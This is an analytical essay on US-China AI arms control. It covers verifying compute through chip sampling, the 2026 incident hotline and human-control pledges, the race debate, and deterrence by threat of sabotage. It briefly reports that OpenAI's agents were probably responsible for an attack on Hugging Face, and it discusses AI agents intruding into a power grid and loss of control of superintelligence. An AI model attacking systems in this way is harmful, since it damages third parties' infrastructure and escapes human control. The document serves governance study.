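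### General-purpose models and battlefield autonomy

An agreement on the most capable general-purpose models would start with one advantage, because companies in just two countries, the United States and China, train most of them. In other respects, AI resembles biology more than battleships. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital fix them or help an army exploit them, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Such models are also spreading through the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe find agreements hardest when a technology is widely used by civilians and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones.

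Governments would also struggle to agree on who was ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. By contrast, the great powers could agree on the ratio of their battleships by adding up their tonnage.

Limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval, would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be the same aircraft with different software, which an army could change in minutes. To check, inspectors would have to examine the code of a front-line weapon, and few armies would let them. Even the victims of an attack may be unable to tell whether a person approved it, so the restraint that worked for poison gas would be harder to sustain. Scharre and Lamberth still think states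 could limit some military uses of AI under the right conditions.

Nuclear launch decisions are probably the easiest place to begin, because few states have nuclear weapons and a mistake could destroy all of those states. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

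### What inspectors could check

The physical side of AI is much easier to see than the software. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that satellites can find and that use as much electricity as a town. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits, so inspectors could in principle track chips from the factory.

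Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is working on. Inspectors would examine the records from a sample of chips, and the chips' owner would have to show that the records came from permitted training.

Inspectors can detect a secret training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. The country could instead use 1,000 chips for ten times as long, which lowers the chance in a single inspection to 26%. But the run would then last through ten inspections instead of one, which raises the overall chance of discovery back to 95%.

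Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss any that were smuggled or undeclared. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions alleged smuggling of advanced American chips to China, which suggests that sales records are incomplete. A developer can also rent chips in a third country, so an agreement between two governments would need help from other governments.

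American policy may be making chips harder to count. Export restrictions slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips, as Trump has acknowledged, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Foreign governments could count chips from a Chinese supply chain only with China's cooperation.

Much of the technology for inspection is also unproven. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check on large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these to verify compliance without exposing secrets. But many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined attacker.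 A government with access to the chips might tamper with them, and the inspecting country might use its equipment to spy.

Even perfect checks on large training runs would leave gaps. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit weakens over time. A finished model also fits on a few storage drives, and inspectors cannot prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

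### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun with a step far less demanding than limits. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York an alert system for AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

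Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on its term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

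Bessent has given the fullest account of what the talks are for. In September he said they could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention the plans for testing and human control.

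Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). But AI is not among the four points of the declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin that day (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

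The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

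| Arrangement | How the governments announced it | What they have not publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Written statements from both, September | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens after an alert |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements from both, September | A shared agenda |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview, November | Which operations are major, what a human must do, how anybody would check |

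The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November, but by the 17th neither government had announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear whether they meant the summit to count as that exchange.

### Why the definition of an incident matters

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. These details matter because the channel is supposed to stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate.

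Suppose American officials find Chinese AI agents inside a power grid and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe that China would call promptly after 80% of accidents and that, to gain time, it would make a false call after 20% of attacks. If China calls, the chance that this is an attack falls from 50% to 20%. If it doesn't call, the chance rises to 80%. Without a channel, the Americans could infer nothing from China's silence.

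A channel can therefore make things worse if a country is slow to notice its own accidents. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese network, the American government would have had nothing to report that week, and Chinese officials might have read its silence as a sign of guilt. A government can only pass on what its companies have noticed and told it, so the channel needs companies to report accidents to their own government quickly. The two governments could also agree to call as soon as they suspect an accident, and not to treat silence as evidence of an attack.

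Even with a clear definition, the channel would be closer to the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents than to an arms treaty, because it would be used to share safety information and would impose no limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects cooperation to begin with non-sensitive technical information and considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

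### Whether the two countries are in the same race

American officials usually describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Bessent said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins".

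Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputed this picture in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little public evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI for a decisive advantage over the United States, and argued that its policies put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He also warned that the story could become true if American efforts to win persuaded China that it had to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reached a similar view in October 2026, though it says only that China does not "yet" appear bent on such a race.

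There is evidence on the other side. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has described AGI as the company's goal, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Published policy also doesn't rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet biologists showed.

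These claims are partly about different competitions. Chinese and American companies clearly compete to build better models, and the two countries' armed forces compete to use them. Neither fact shows that the Chinese government believes whichever country reaches superintelligence first will dominate the other, the belief that would make a race so dangerous. On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the government still seems more plausible, but it is a judgement about intentions, which can change before outsiders notice.

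The dispute matters less for American policy than it may seem. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the United States is far ahead, and in the Armstrong model a leader that knows this can be more careful. Chan similarly thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks.

### Whether threats of sabotage could enforce restraint

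If inspectors can't ensure that states show restraint, the threat of sabotage might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to gain control of the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. The rivals might corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state would then hold back because it expected the others to stop it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. It recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke a response, and build data centres far from cities.

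Their argument has some support. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and states have sabotaged rivals before without starting a war. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

Critics question the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim strikes back afterwards, whereas a saboteur has to act first, on incomplete evidence about a rival's progress. Suppose a state would lose 500 if its rival's project succeeded. Sabotage would certainly stop the project but carries a 10% chance of a war in which the state would lose 1,000, an expected loss of 100. The state will therefore attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. If it becomes that confident only after the rival has finished training, the threat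 comes too late. If it overestimates the rival's progress, as American intelligence did with Soviet missiles, it may start a war over a project that was going to fail.

The threat of sabotage becomes more credible if the state making it also fears that its rival will lose control of the system. That state then has a reason to attack even a project that would never give the rival an advantage. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Governments that shared his view would be quicker to threaten sabotage and to carry it out.

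Sabotage would also weaken the incident channel. A state that expects sabotage will suspect an attack whenever a training run fails, and a saboteur can use the channel to claim that its intrusion was an accident.

Nuclear history suggests that attacks drive weapons programmes into hiding. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 led Iraq to start the secret programme that inspectors found a decade later, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025. Threats of sabotage could delay a dangerous AI project, but they would give every government a reason to hide its data centres from the inspectors that a lasting agreement would need.
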